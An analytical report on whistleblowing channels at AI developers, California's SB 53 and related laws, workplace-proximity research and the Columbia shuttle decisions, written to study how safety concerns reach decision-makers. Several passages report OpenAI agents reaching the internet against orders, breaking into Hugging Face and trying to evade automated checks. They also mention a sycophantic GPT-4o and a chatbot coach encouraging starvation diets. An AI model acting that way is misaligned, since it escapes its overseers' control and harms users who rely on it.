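OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates misconduct, such as fraud or an intentional breach of safety rules, from "AI Safety Concerns". The second category covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI prefers staff to raise these in ordinary discussions first. If that fails, they can go to the Compliance team or use an anonymous line that lets Compliance reply without learning who they are.

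Anthropic lists three channels in its *Voluntary Commitments*: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy contains the company's public commitments on managing the risks of powerful models. Anthropic published the rules for the anonymous channel in December 2025. Its other misconduct policies were still private, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises AI employees and campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

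Google DeepMind had not published a whistleblowing policy by January 2026. Its staff can raise concerns through the channels in Google's code of conduct, which also forbids retaliation, according to *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic's anonymous channel | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
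| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors | Employees, directors, apparently research partners | No published policy of its own |
| About what | Misconduct, or any risk of harm from its AI | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Google's general code applies |
| To whom | Compliance, for safety concerns | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer | Channels in Google's code |
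| Anonymously | Yes | Yes | No published policy |
| Promise of a reply | Misconduct: acknowledgement in 2 working days, update in 30 days. Safety: notice when the review ends | None mentioned by AIWI | No published policy |
| Protection | Ban on retaliation, including for reports to authorities | Ban on retaliation | Ban on retaliation in Google's code |

OpenAI's policy covers more subjects, but when an employee raises a safety concern, compliance only checks whether "the right decision makers" have enough information. It can pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a committee of directors, or conclude that the right people have already decided. An employee who thinks those people understood the problem and still chose badly may have no further recourse. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found no way to appeal. This narrow review is defensible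 because compliance officers are poorly placed to overrule researchers on a technical question, and a company that reconsidered every disputed decision would struggle to release anything.

A report through Anthropic's anonymous channel may be easier to prove, because the employee can point to a written commitment the company has broken. But an analyst worried about the invented sports coach and its starvation diets would have no such commitment to cite, and would probably have to use the general forum. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who receives the channel's reports, may also have approved the work they criticise. Staff can bypass that officer only when the report is about the officer's own behaviour.

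AIWI judged that OpenAI's new policy significantly or partly addressed 8 of the 13 recommendations AIWI had made about the previous version. It praised the two-day and 30-day targets, but OpenAI promises these only for misconduct. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) graded eight companies' written policies on separate features. Four companies scored 10 for anonymous two-way reporting and three scored zero. Only two scored above 2 for making the policy easy to find for everyone it covers. Because the grades cover only the written policies, a company could score well and still ignore the reports it receives.

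### Whether staff use the channels

No leading AI company publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to them, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*, although Anthropic once informally gave the evaluation group METR some information about usage. A low number would not necessarily be a good sign, because AIWI cites a study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US companies, which found that companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller fines and lawsuits. Companies with more reports may hear about problems sooner, or well-run companies may attract more reports.

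AIWI interviewed current and former AI company staff and found that many did not know about or understand their employer's system for raising concerns. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or get them into trouble. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, and people who speak to a whistleblowing charity may be more distrustful than their colleagues. AIWI also cites a Dutch evaluation of more than 70 companies' systems that ranked Google among the bottom three, but the evaluation covered Google generally and not its AI laboratory specifically.

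Figures from finance suggest that reporting internally can be risky. According to AIWI, three quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission had first reported inside their company, but 95% of the retaliation cases it documented involved people who had done so. Most retaliation would fall on internal reporters even if internal and external reporting were equally risky, because most people report internally first. An employer also can't punish someone for a tip it doesn't know about. The gap between 75% and 95% is some evidence of extra risk, though the two figures describe different groups of people.

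OpenAI fired three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, which may have made its staff more cautious. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang allege that the company punished them for speaking openly about safety or working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denies this and says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information. The company called it a "breach of trust" in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

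Some details come from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch and two co-authors (2026). Korbak had been a contact for one of the outside groups investigating the Hugging Face incident. Wang says an IT error led her to open an executive's email by accident, and that she reported it within minutes. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Koch also leads AIWI, so this criticism and AIWI's gradings are not independent.

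OpenAI's policy lists mishandling restricted data and unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. If OpenAI's account is right, it applied rules that staff could read in advance, but if the researchers are right, employees can lose their jobs for talking to outside evaluators even when their jobs include doing so. Colleagues who can't tell which account is true have a reason to say less to outsiders, and perhaps to Compliance too.

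### What SB 53 covers

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to companies that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and adds duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Its whistleblower section (reproduced on the legal website FindLaw) builds on an older California law that protects employees in any industry who report legal violations.

The older law matters because SB 53 made several voluntary practices mandatory. A large AI developer must now publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and must not make materially false statements about those risks. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. As the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains, any employee, whatever their job, can report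 the company to the authorities if they have reasonable cause to believe it has broken one of these rules.

Reporting a danger when nobody has broken a law is harder. SB 53 protects only a *covered employee*, someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This person must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a *catastrophic risk*. According to the definitions on FindLaw, that is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

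- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Under SB 53, an employee can take a concern to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The law does not list journalists or outside evaluators. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cited more than two dozen sources, but SB 53 does not explicitly protect an employee who talks to the press.

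Large developers must also let covered employees report such dangers, or breaches of SB 53, anonymously inside the company. Each month, the company must tell the reporter how the investigation is going and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. It may withhold a report from an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing, but the law does not require it to. Someone in Sutskever's position might therefore still hesitate to report, for fear that the chief executive would bury the complaint.

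The quarterly report could help with a problem OpenAI's directors had in 2022, when they learned of the release in India only because an employee mentioned it. With the report, directors would not depend entirely on the chief executive's account. But they would see only concerns raised through this channel, and might never hear of one raised in a meeting or on Slack. AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy did not explicitly promise monthly updates or quarterly reports, though the company may provide both in practice.

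An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the protected report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway. This helps employees because employers rarely admit to retaliation. For example, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The higher standard would help her only if her concerns involved a breach of law or a catastrophic risk, and concerns about child safety would often involve neither.

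It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee. The Institute for Law & AI thinks most people whose work relates to AI safety are likely to qualify, and perhaps many security staff too, but a court could read the definition more narrowly. The definition excludes contractors, although companies often use them for testing. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces the narrow eligibility to late amendments. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a large AI developer, so a lawsuit by the employee is the more serious threat.

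### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's new AI safety law has no whistleblower provisions. But the state's general whistleblower law can cover a serious danger to even one person, so some New York employees may be better protected than Californians.

Illinois passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in 2026, which defines a covered employee the same way as California's SB 53. Both laws require an anonymous reporting process, monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents these as going beyond California. The more important additions are a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents and annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The auditors must assess a company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the authority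 to carry out its safety commitments.

The EU protects more people. Its whistleblowing directive covers suppliers, unpaid advisers and evaluators as well as employees, and requires internal channels at companies with more than 50 staff, according to AIWI. OpenAI's appendix for EU countries says the rules can also protect someone who goes public, for instance if the authorities did not act in time or the danger is imminent. But the EU protections it describes concern breaches of EU law, so an employee may still have to link a danger to a specific rule. As of August 2026, US federal law had no equivalent for AI employees, and Sayidali and colleagues were urging Congress to pass one.

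### Three concerns under the law

The cases at OpenAI show how much of this would have helped, supposing that today's Californian rules had applied to each of them.

SB 53 would not have protected an investigator who wanted to report the future Tumbler Ridge attacker to the Canadian police. The attacker used a gun, and however many people she had threatened, the model would not have been helping with one of the listed weapons, acting without human oversight or evading control. Foreign police are also not among the recipients that SB 53 names. The older law might protect an investigator who reasonably believed that OpenAI was breaking the law by staying silent. OpenAI argues that it had no legal duty to warn anyone, and no court has decided the question.

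She could have used OpenAI's current policy, which covers risks to people outside the company. But Compliance would have found that about a dozen employees had already discussed the case. It could easily have concluded that the right people had made the decision, and closed her report without considering whether they were wrong.

A tester who thought the April 2025 version of GPT-4o was too flattering would have no protection under SB 53, because flattery is not one of the three kinds of behaviour and it harms people one at a time. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a model could threaten hundreds of lives through separate events without creating a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The older law wouldn't help either, because the framework OpenAI must publish and follow covers catastrophic risks, and no other law clearly forbids releasing a sycophantic chatbot.

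Testers face a further difficulty because their job is to find faults. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) warns that US states do not consistently protect what employees say as part of their normal duties, so an employer can argue that a routine test report was never whistleblowing. OpenAI's policy does cover testers' concerns, since its examples include misleading outputs and gaps in launch processes. But it sets no deadline for reviewing a safety concern, and a tester who objects the day before a launch needs an answer that day.

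The law comes closest to protecting a researcher who sees an agent reach the internet against orders, because SB 53 covers models in development and evading the developer's control is one of the behaviours it lists. The researcher would still need reasonable cause to believe that the risk was large enough. In May 2026, a researcher would have struggled to argue from the notes and internet access that staff saw that OpenAI's agents might cause a billion dollars in damage. By mid-July the agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a researcher could reasonably have feared a much more destructive attack. SB 53 probably would not have protected a researcher who gave a warning in May, but probably would have by mid-July if the researcher's job involved managing such risks.

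By July, a researcher without that responsibility might have had another way to raise a concern. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring can count as a critical safety incident if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to elicit it. The agents tried to evade automated checks. If OpenAI was required to report this to the state within 15 days and did not, any employee with reasonable cause to believe that it had missed a required report could have reported the failure.

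Even in May, a covered researcher could probably have used the anonymous internal channel, which requires only a good-faith belief in the danger. Protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, so someone could use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them. Even if OpenAI had met the law's deadlines for handling a report, the tests might not have been stopped before the agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. For a report filed on 26 May, the first monthly update would have been due in late June, and the directors might not have seen the report until late August.

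## What workplace studies found about distance and informal ties

The practical case for seating people who find problems near people who can fix them is speed. A formal report can take weeks to get an answer, but a security engineer at the next desk could have heard about the OpenAI agents' notes the afternoon a colleague noticed them. No published study appears to have tested this idea on trust and safety staff at an AI developer.

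*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a paper on AI ethics work inside companies, called the relationship between trust and safety and AI ethics "underexamined" and asked for research that could trace causes. TSPA's *Approaches to Trust & Safety* says a team's structure affects how well it detects violations and how it makes decisions. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests safety research may go best when it is done close to AI development, because researchers then understand the systems better. These are reasonable opinions, but the measurements all come from other workplaces, so applying them to an AI company is an inference.

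### Telling distance apart from everything else

The classic work is Thomas Allen's 1970s research on how engineers communicate. *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) cites it as evidence that information spreads better between people who are near each other. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) lists Allen's later work with Gunter Henn among the studies in which meeting in person encouraged phone calls and emails instead of replacing them.

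Simply comparing neighbours with distant colleagues can mislead, however. Companies seat people together when they expect them to work together, so many neighbours would have talked a lot anyway. Three newer studies avoid much of this problem by using events that changed the distance between colleagues for unrelated reasons.

Emanuel and colleagues used the pandemic's office closures to study how proximity affects feedback among software engineers at a large online retailer, where colleagues must review each code change before it goes live. Some teams sat in one building, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. While the offices were open, engineers on the one-building teams received 1.92 (23.9%) more comments per program. After everyone went home in 2020, seating no longer mattered, but these engineers still received about 0.45 more comments. Something other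 than proximity must explain that remaining difference, perhaps the kind of people on those teams. The researchers therefore attribute only the other 1.47 comments to proximity, an effect of 18.3%.

This method, *difference-in-differences*, assumes that both kinds of team would otherwise have changed in the same way. The sample included 1,055 engineers and 174,014 comments.

Catalini studied laboratories that had to move during asbestos removal at the Jussieu university campus in Paris. After France banned asbestos from public buildings, the campus spent 17 years removing it, in five waves of moves that began in 1997. Laboratories often had to leave at short notice and had little influence over where they went. Many got neighbours they had not chosen, so Catalini could compare what pairs of laboratories did before and after they became, or stopped being, neighbours.

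The third study, *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, used data on the emails, calendars, messages and calls of 61,182 US Microsoft employees for the first half of 2020. Microsoft sent its staff home in March of that year. Yang, Holtz and colleagues reasoned that employees who were already working from home would show the effect of the pandemic alone, so they subtracted that group's change from everyone else's to isolate the effect of remote work.

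All three designs support a causal claim about the workplace studied, but none of them examined enforcement analysts and model trainers. The retailer's study is less similar to that case than it may seem, because it varied the distance between people with the same manager, and the comments that disappeared all came from teammates. An analyst and a training researcher usually have different managers, so seating them together would not necessarily produce the same 18.3% increase.

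### Meeting people and staying in touch

Becoming neighbours made pairs of Paris laboratories 3.5 times as likely to do research together. Most of the effect came from pairs that would otherwise have struggled to find each other, for example because their members went to different conferences. In an experiment Catalini cites, putting randomly chosen scientists in the same room for 90 minutes to share information made pairs of them 75% more likely to apply for a grant together.

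When neighbouring laboratories moved apart again, they did not work together significantly less, though a small loss could have gone undetected. This fits the argument of Clancy, who reviews research on innovation in the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, that physical closeness matters a great deal for starting a working relationship and much less once it exists.

If that holds at AI companies, an analyst could spend three months sitting with the training team, return to her desk and still know who to ask. That would be much cheaper than moving a department. Anthropic's temporary transfers of staff to security and safeguards in April 2026 may have created such ties as a by-product.

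The Microsoft study is the closest match to trust and safety work in that it measured contact between groups. Remote work cut the share of collaboration time that employees spent with people in other groups by about a quarter. People formed more connections within their own groups, added fewer new collaborators and dropped fewer old ones. Yang and colleagues found that coworkers' remote work mattered about as much as a person's own. By inference, an analyst who comes to the office every day will gain little from it if the researchers stay at home.

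Hybrid work, which mixes office and home, has a similar problem. *Employee innovation during office work, work from home and hybrid work* points out that hybrid workers can get the benefits of collaborating in person only if they are in the office at the same time as their key colleagues. If two people at Anthropic came in for only the expected quarter of the time and chose their days independently, they would overlap on one working day in sixteen, or roughly once every three weeks.

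Putting people in nearby buildings, or most of a team in one room, may not help much either. At the online retailer, a ten-minute walk between buildings reduced feedback as much as a distance of several states. When a single remote colleague joined a team that sat together, feedback dropped sharply even among the people who still shared a room. This was probably because the team moved its short daily meetings online to include the new colleague, and everyone lost the chat before and after. A company that puts its analysts and researchers in different buildings on the same campus might therefore gain very little from having them close.

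*Governing relational opportunity in hybrid work*, a recent research synthesis, describes remote and hybrid employees who knew who had the knowledge they needed but lacked the confidence to approach them. Companies' official efforts to encourage informal contact did not automatically bring back useful conversations.

Remote staff may be able to make up some of the loss. *Experienced teammates increase productivity in remote work*, a study of a fully remote Japanese company, found that employees produced more when their teammates had been at the company longer, especially if the employees were new. More communication had no comparable effect. The researchers' preferred explanation is that long-serving colleagues know who knows what. An abuse investigator who works from home might therefore gain more from a long-serving teammate than from another chat channel.

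### Getting a complicated pattern across

A team that finds the right researcher still has to get the knowledge it needs from them. In 1999 Morten Hansen published a study of 120 product development projects in 41 divisions of a large electronics company. It distinguished strong ties between divisions from *weak ties*, in which people know each other only slightly or have little contact. According to AcaWiki's summary, *The search-transfer problem*, projects with weaker ties finished sooner when the knowledge they needed was already written down and could be understood on its own. Weaker ties made projects take longer when the knowledge was hard to write down and depended on other things.

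Weak ties are good for searching because a person can keep many of them, in many departments, without much effort, but they are poor for teaching someone something difficult. Hansen's study compared existing projects without changing anyone's ties, so it is weaker evidence of cause than the three studies above. For example, managers may have built strong ties where they already expected trouble.

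In the invented case of the strict sports coach, the analyst might know one person on the training side, whom she met in her first week. Even with this weak tie, he can tell her which group works on how the chatbot plays a character. She then writes to a stranger in that group and attaches two conversations. The stranger sees a coach recommending smaller portions and an early night, which looks like ordinary advice. The analyst is alarmed because the portions shrink every few days, the user mentions a maths test, and she has seen forty accounts go the same way. This is complex knowledge in Hansen's sense, and a brief message to a stranger conveys it poorly.

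Hansen's result suggests two remedies here. The analyst and the researcher could strengthen their tie by spending an afternoon going through cases together, as far as privacy rules allow. Or the analyst could simplify what she knows by turning it into a set of test conversations with the dangerous turns marked. The test set will last longer than the tie, but she may need the afternoon first to learn what a researcher would find convincing.

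*The Strength of Weak Ties You Can Trust* (2004), which surveyed staff at three companies, presents trust as the link between strong ties and useful knowledge. A reviewer with a record of being right might therefore persuade people she hardly knows, which is another reason for companies to track whose warnings were justified.

Closeness also seems to improve the quality of conversation. Engineers who sat near their teammates asked more follow-up questions about the comments they received. When they moved apart, they disproportionately lost comments that an algorithm rated as helpful and well reasoned. The analyst needs the stranger to ask a follow-up question. If he asked how many other accounts showed the pattern, she could answer at once, and her answer would make her case look very different.

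### Faster answers and better ones

People who favour working side by side often mention quick answers. In the interviews reported in *Is working from home the new workplace panacea?*, most participants felt more productive at home but missed being able to walk over to a colleague and get an instant reply. Several of the studies measured either the speed of replies or their accuracy, but not both, so they do not show whether faster replies were also correct.

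| Setting | What changed | Speed or amount of work | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online retailer | Engineers sat near teammates | Senior engineers wrote less code | More useful comments, fewer bugs |
| Paris laboratories | Laboratories became neighbours | Joint research became likelier | More highly cited papers, but more weak ones too |
| Microsoft | Nearly everyone worked from home | Fewer hours of meetings and calls, more messages | Not measured |
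| Electronics company | Ties between divisions were weaker | Faster with simple knowledge, slower with complex knowledge | Not measured |

The retailer provides the best evidence on quality. After it told staff to come in three days a week, engineers whose teammates were in the same building became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug than engineers on scattered teams. That is a large difference, since only 3.5% of all programs had one. The engineers came in for an average of 1.9 days a week, so they didn't need to be together all week.

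In Paris, being neighbours made collaborating laboratories 1.36 times as likely to produce a paper in the top quarter by citations, but neighbours also produced more weak papers. Catalini's explanation is that proximity makes it easier to put effort into a good idea but also makes a mediocre idea seem worth trying. The same might happen with concerns about a model. An analyst who sits three metres from a researcher can explain a serious problem properly, but she will probably also mention several things that do not deserve his time.

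None of these studies measured whether companies made the right decision, which is what matters most for a safety concern. An accident investigation covers only one case, but it shows in unusual detail how a quick informal request can fail to influence a decision.

### Three requests for pictures of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a large piece of insulating foam hit its left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day but could not see the damage, so they wanted the US military to take pictures of the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, whose August 2003 report NASA keeps online, counted three separate requests:

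- **17 January:** Bob Page, who chaired the group that studied launch film, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center, in person.
- **21 January:** Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, phoned Lambert Austin, the head of shuttle systems integration. White's employees were helping to analyse the strike.
- **21 January:** Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the team doing that analysis, emailed Paul Shack, a manager in Rocha's own engineering directorate.

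During a flight, such requests were supposed to go through the Mission Evaluation Room and the Mission Management Team to the Flight Dynamics Officer, but none of the three requests did. The first two were informal. The board regarded Rocha's email as a formal request, but it went up the engineering directorate's chain of command instead of the mission's, so managers saw it as something the engineers would like to have rather than something the flight needed.

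Hale was a good person to ask. According to *Decision-making during the flight*, Spaceflight Now's reprint of part of the board's report, he held a Top Secret clearance and knew from an earlier job how to request military images. On the morning of 22 January he phoned a Defense Department representative at Kennedy, who was not the official contact for such requests. Within an hour, the representative had called US Strategic Command, where staff began working out which cameras and telescopes they could use. Hale also asked a colleague to arrange an official request through the Flight Dynamics Officer.

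Meanwhile Austin told Linda Ham about the request. Ham chaired the Mission Management Team and had not authorised it. She asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for the pictures, and they said they did not. At 8:30 a.m., within 90 minutes of the request, a NASA liaison officer cancelled it.

Hale's knowledge and contacts got a military command working on the problem in about an hour, but they did not give him the authority to keep it working. Ham looked for someone with authority who backed the request for photos and found nobody, and she never asked the engineers who were analysing the strike. The board criticised managers for asking who wanted the photos instead of whether the photos were worth having.

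The informal route could also be slow. Page asked Hale on 17 January, just before a holiday weekend, and Hale made his call five days later. The board thought the shuttle Atlantis might have been able to rescue the crew if managers had established before the seventh day of the flight, 22 January, that the damage could be catastrophic. The first request was therefore the most valuable, but no rule set a deadline for answering it.

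The cancellation also misled the engineers, who took it as a refusal of their own request, although it was partly a response to Hale's call. A United Space Alliance manager told the team's other co-chair that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked what that meant, most of the team shrugged. The engineers had to show that the damage was serious before they could get the pictures they needed to judge it.

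Rocha wrote an email calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it, because he did not want to bypass his managers. The next day an employee of Mission Control's directorate offered to pursue the request through its own channels. Rocha declined, since he expected the shuttle managers to refuse again. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

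The managers' own informal ties did harm. Calvin Schomburg, an engineer with close connections to them, assured them that any damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles would only need maintenance after landing. Schomburg was an expert on tiles, but the foam might have hit the front edge of the wing, which was made of a different material. The managers did not ask whether his expertise extended to that material. They trusted an acquaintance who was easy to reach, while a team of analysts struggled to get their attention.

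NASA (2013) observed in a case study that the analysts should have become a "Tiger Team", a status with clearly defined roles and responsibilities, but never did. The board's main organisational remedy also concerned authority. It wanted an independent body to control technical requirements, with, in a phrase NASA quotes, "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost".

Something similar could happen at an AI company, though this is an inference from a very different organisation. An analyst might persuade a friend on call to pause a training run at night. In the morning, a manager asks who requested the pause, learns that nobody with authority did, and restarts the run. The analyst may then believe that the company considered her concern and rejected it, when the manager never heard it. She should still call the friend, because a pause gives the company time to consider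 her concern, but she also needs to send her reasons that night to whoever can decide whether to restart the run.

The Columbia case can't show how often informal routes fail, because the board investigated only after the flight ended in disaster. When a phone call between friends prevents an accident, there is no such investigation.

### What closeness can cost

Advising nearby colleagues takes time. At the online retailer, experienced engineers wrote less code when they sat near their teammates, and the difference disappeared when the offices closed. A senior researcher who sits beside the enforcement team might likewise train fewer models. The company may consider advising that team a good use of her time, but it should expect the lower output and not count it against her.

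*Longitudinal Effects of Activity-Based Flexible Office Design on Teamwork* followed staff who moved to an office where people shared desks. In three rounds of interviews, between 64% and 71% said working with other teams had become easier. But members of the same team, now scattered around the building, talked less in person. An analyst who moves next to the researchers could lose touch with other reviewers in the same way, and those reviewers are the ones who would notice if her judgements began to drift from theirs.

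Groups that work near each other may also come to think alike. The Paris laboratories that became neighbours grew more similar in the topics they studied and the papers they cited, while those that moved apart grew less similar. This can help when two groups need a common language, but it is less useful when one group is supposed to catch what the other misses. Reviewers who spend every day with researchers might gradually focus on the kinds of misuse that researchers find interesting and pay less attention to dull, common ones such as romance scams.

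A reviewer may also hesitate to block a launch if she eats lunch every day with the person who has worked on it for six months. This is only a guess, since none of these studies tested it. Friendship could also make it easier to object, because a friend is less likely to take an objection as an attack. Still, the risk is one more reason to give someone outside the team the power to stop a launch.

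Informal ties are also unequal. Women at the online retailer lost more feedback than men when apart from their teammates, partly because they asked fewer colleagues for comments when they couldn't ask in person. New and young engineers also lost more. If an AI company relies on people knowing each other to pass on concerns, a warning from a popular engineer at headquarters may reach more people than a better one from a new reviewer in another country. Contract staff who review content for an outside supplier may not know anyone at the company to ask.

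Finally, a conversation leaves no record for others to check. Page's and White's requests were spoken, which made it harder to find out where the idea of taking pictures had come from and how many engineers supported it. At an AI company, directors, auditors and courts would have the same difficulty with a warning someone gave in a corridor. After such a conversation, the person who raised the concern can send a short message that states the problem, what she wants done and who she thinks should decide. This takes a few minutes, and if she has the wrong person, the recipient can tell her.

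## What interview studies say about everyday work between teams

Most of the cases above became public because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to everyday work. Researchers have learned more about everyday work by interviewing people in *responsible AI*, many of whom review AI products for harm. Their jobs differ from trust and safety work, but they also find problems that others have to fix.

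*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies. Its nine authors started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed papers published between 2018 and August 2025 and based on research with people who work on AI in industry. All nine had written papers that qualified, and five work at Microsoft Research, so they know the field well but are not independent of it.

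Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 people each, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interview studies are a good way to find out what frustrates people, but they can't show how common a problem is or whether a remedy works.

Until about 2022, the work was mostly improvised. A developer might notice a biased result by accident, or start a check after a casual chat at work. Since 2023, more companies have had specialised jobs, routine tests and written procedures. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they thought AI ethics was being taken more seriously.

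Support for this work has not kept up, and more than 120 of the papers reported that companies give it a lower priority than building and launching products. That count doesn't show what share of companies do this, and researchers who ask about obstacles will hear about them. Still, the complaint appears in papers from the earliest to the latest, which makes it hard to dismiss.

Engineers struggle to explain test results to designers, managers and compliance staff, while people trained in ethics, law or design struggle to turn principles into something engineers can build. User researchers and programme managers often act as go-betweens. At some companies, customer service and trust and safety teams now also help bring users' reports into formal audits.

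### Late reviews and goodwill

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, some of them in trust and safety teams. Most found their colleagues friendly and willing to help, but problems arose when helping took time. Product teams often asked for a review after training a model and shortly before launch, when any serious objection could delay the release. Sam (a pseudonym) faced "this pressure to get this thing out" rather than hostility.

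*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), a later study, supports this. It draws on interviews with 17 people in China about *red teaming*, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. One tester's boss hinted that the testers should let the defending engineers win, to avoid trouble later. The participants were 26 years old on average, and more than half had under a year's experience, so they may have been easier to pressure than a senior tester at OpenAI.

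Reviewers who couldn't require a change had to persuade people. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, would find out who had the most influence on a product team before deciding whom to invite to his presentations of results. Ayesha had to keep asking engineers for things without asking too often. Reviewers put more effort into teams that cared and sometimes gave up on the others, which is a sensible use of one person's time but leaves the least interested teams with the least review.

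Some managers see no need for review. One director told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team because the company was well managed and such problems rarely surfaced, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes a similar attitude among developers at one organisation that wanted everyone to adopt its responsible AI procedures. The researchers observed meetings and interviewed staff, and concluded that staff resistance was a bigger problem than any fault in the tools.

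### Turning a harm into a number

Product teams work towards metrics such as revenue or monthly users, and tend to ask reviewers for numbers too. James, an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, worked on whether to slow down some of its AI products to make them safer. To win the argument, his team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a product alone than by slowing it down. He never saw such evidence while he was there.

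When reviewers did offer engineers a way to measure fairness, the engineers asked what score they needed: "Is it 80%? 85%?" Often neither the law nor the research set a passing score. In the invented case of the strict sports coach, someone would have to decide how many starvation diets per million conversations were acceptable, and the analyst can't determine that number from one mother's message.

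Teams can also take false comfort from numbers. According to Deng and colleagues, some practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. One person Ren and colleagues interviewed had tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. Such a test is easy to repeat and its results are easy to count, but it would miss the cheerful coach, who uses only ordinary words.

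How companies reward their own researchers adds to the difficulty. Drawing on their experience of trust and safety research, Menking, Elswah and colleagues (2025) write in *Bridging Boundaries* that companies may count a researcher's studies per quarter and judge those studies by their effect on features, growth or revenue. Under such a system, a researcher whose finding would reduce growth has a weaker case for promotion, however useful the finding is.

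### Who can stop a launch

Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice president would back the team when it got in the way of a launch. Interviewees wanted reviews early in development and the authority to require changes. Three years later, Deng and colleagues still found many responsible AI staff working within timetables and budgets set by product teams.

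What happens to a concern also depends on how much it threatens the company's plans. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people, mostly software engineers, about their ethical concerns at work and interviewed 21 of them. One engineer reported an error in a safety simulation for construction cranes, and the company immediately investigated and found a data entry mistake. Another suggested making a virtual reality product usable with one hand and was told that "nobody asked for it". A third, who worked for a payday lender, thought the business itself was wrong but felt he couldn't raise this because it meant asking the founders to close the company.

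The same pattern may help explain why Anthropic's staff could deal with the spam risk in the computer use tool while OpenAI's testers could not delay the GPT-4o update. Dealing with the spam risk meant adding defences, whereas the testers were questioning a product that users liked.

People chose whether to answer this survey, so Widder and colleagues could not estimate how common such concerns were. Later surveys suggest that they are widespread. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reported on a 2024 survey of 421 developers, more than half of whom regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), Olson, Fischer and colleagues surveyed 217 software practitioners and found that they often lacked the support to deal with ethical problems. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews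 with 40 developers, found that they had some authority to intervene but often didn't notice how many ethical decisions they were making.

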